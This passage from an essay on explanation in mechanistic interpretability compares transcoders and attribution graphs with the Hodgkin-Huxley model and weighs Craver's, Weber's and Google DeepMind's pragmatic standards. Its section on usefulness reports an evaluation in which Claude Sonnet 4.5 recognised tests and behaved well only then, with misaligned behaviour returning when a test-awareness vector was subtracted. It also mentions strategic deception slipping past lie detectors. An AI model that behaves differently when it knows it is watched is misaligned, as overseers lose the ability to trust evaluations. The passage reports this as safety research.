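Hodgkin and Huxley could not look inside the membrane, but researchers can read and change every weight and activation in a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom. This access favours replacement models in one way, because researchers can test claims about mechanism immediately instead of waiting decades for new instruments, but it also gives them less excuse for not testing them. Physiologists needed more information about the membrane, while interpretability researchers already have all the information about the network and need a description of it that a person can follow.

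Transcoders have far more fitted terms than the 1952 model, which counts against them. The 1952 model has six fitted rate functions, two chosen powers and a few constants. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. If the residual stream contained only 1,000 numbers, a low figure chosen for illustration, the encoder alone would need 30 billion weights. With so much freedom, a transcoder has many more ways to produce the right output by the wrong steps. This is partly offset because the transcoder has to match the output of every layer on a great deal of text, and because only about 235 features are active on an average token, so the explanation for any one token is far smaller than the full transcoder.

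The two kinds of model also come from different data. Hodgkin and Huxley chose the voltages for their records, whereas researchers usually fit a transcoder to activity recorded while the network processes ordinary text, and intervene only afterwards, as a check. By Weber's standard this is a disadvantage, though a smaller one than it first appears. People can mistake a barometer's reading for the cause of a storm because air pressure affects both. An MLP layer's output has no such hidden cause, because the layer's input determines it completely. However, some parts of the input nearly always occur together in ordinary text, so a transcoder may treat them as one thing, as it did with Olah's repeated input. Training on deliberately altered inputs should reduce this problem, and is easy to do with a network.

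Physiologists had something definite to find because ion channels exist. Several independent methods eventually identified the channel as a protein, and most of the argument about pores ended. A similar outcome isn't guaranteed for networks. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features are the basic units of a network's computation, as cells are of an organism, but admit that their notion of a feature "remains fuzzy". If a network has no single correct set of parts, a transcoder can't fail by missing it, which makes Craver's test harder to apply. But then a replacement model also can't achieve the best possible outcome, in which its features turn out to be the network's real parts, much as the moving charge of 1952 turned out to be real.

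### What should an explanation of a network match?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are the closest to Craver among writers on explanation in interpretability. They call mechanistic faithfulness "explanatory faithfulness". They argue that a trained network already contains an idealised explanation of its own behaviour, and that interpretability researchers should try to extract it. In their view, a proper explanation describes real entities and a causal chain with no unexplained gaps, so an attribution graph with error nodes is unfinished by that standard.

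Ayonrinde and Jaburi's formal definition is weaker than this. It requires the explanation's intermediate activations to match the network's closely at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder could meet this condition perfectly and still skip a step, as the one for the hand-built network did. Elsewhere in the same paper, they require the causal structure to match at every stage, which the transcoder's would not. They seem to need this stronger wording.

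Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that the explanation inside a network is unique. This is hard to apply in practice, because Méloux and colleagues found, for XOR, that two different algorithms passed the same intervention test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation for people to use depends on the concepts those people start with and what they want to do. They note that even choosing a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are rarely active and combine by addition.

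Williams and colleagues reject the search for what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study organisms, organs, cells and molecules, and no single level is the real one. When a larger transcoder splits one feature into several, it may just be giving a finer description, though researchers often treat the split as a problem. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This is close to Weber's standard, even though they draw heavily on Craver's account of mechanisms.

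Craver could accept most of this, since he also thinks mechanisms exist at many levels. But even if a network has several good descriptions, others can still be bad. A lookup table that skips an intermediate step gives the wrong prediction of what would happen if someone blocked that step, so it is not a higher-level description of the network.

Williams and colleagues also suggest using behaviour as evidence about mechanisms, especially unusual cases and patterns of failure, which applies well to the Dallas case. One could ask Claude 3.5 Haiku about hundreds of small towns that rarely appear near the name of a state capital. The model should do well if it first works out the state, and badly if it has only memorised sentences. This would test for two-step reasoning without relying on a transcoder, though it would not identify the "Texas" features.

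Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, object to studying AI systems piecemeal because this fails to show how a trained system works as a whole. They recommend the coordinated strategies that biologists use to discover mechanisms, and they think society needs to understand whole systems for safety. The history of ion channels supports their advice, since evidence from toxins, gating currents, protein sequences and mutations together established what clamp records alone could not. An attribution graph for one prompt, obtained with one method, does not provide that range of evidence. It is less certain that safety always requires understanding the whole system, and some researchers have reported useful results without it.

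### Is usefulness a better test?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued in 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that researchers should judge all interpretability work by what it achieves on concrete tasks. The team had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It now tries the simplest methods first and chooses "proxy tasks", which are tests on current models meant to show progress towards making future models safe.

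Its main example is an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent, but only because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it did. Researchers derived a vector associated with recognising tests from one pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better, despite years of work on them. Nanda (2025) uses the same case in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for tying research to objective tasks.

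The team also draws on its own work with sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. It reduced their error in reconstructing a network's activations but could not say how useful the reduction was. It learned more by testing a prediction that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would perform better on unfamiliar data, and found that they mostly did not.

Google DeepMind sees some uses for replacement models. It recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool for anyone who already has a trained cross-layer transcoder, and it values sparse autoencoders as a source of hypotheses that nobody had thought of. Neither Google DeepMind nor Craver would count a lower reconstruction error as progress in itself, though their reasons differ.

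The Sonnet 4.5 example shows that usefulness can't fully replace questions about mechanism. For the 8 per cent figure to show how the model behaves when it does not recognise a test, the intervention must have removed that recognition and not caused the bad behaviour in some other way. Google DeepMind calls this a core difficulty. Resolving it requires knowing what the intervention changed, which is the kind of causal question Weber's standard addresses. Povinelli's chimpanzees also had a method that worked, but they kept using it when it no longer made a difference.

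The team also acknowledges that people may optimise for the task and lose sight of the goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit statements of an intention to lie could score perfectly on a test but miss strategic deception. Part of the team's answer is to choose tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the result of an intervention like the Dallas swap before trying it. For tasks like these, usefulness and invariance under intervention are nearly the same standard.

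Some readers rejected the approach for a different reason. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that requiring a plan for impact steers people away from important science, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, another criticism, describes the older approach as a slow bet on understanding whose benefits nobody can specify in advance. The team had anticipated this objection and conceded that it might be right. They agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought that too many already do, and recommended that these researchers check after about two weeks whether an idea is leading anywhere.
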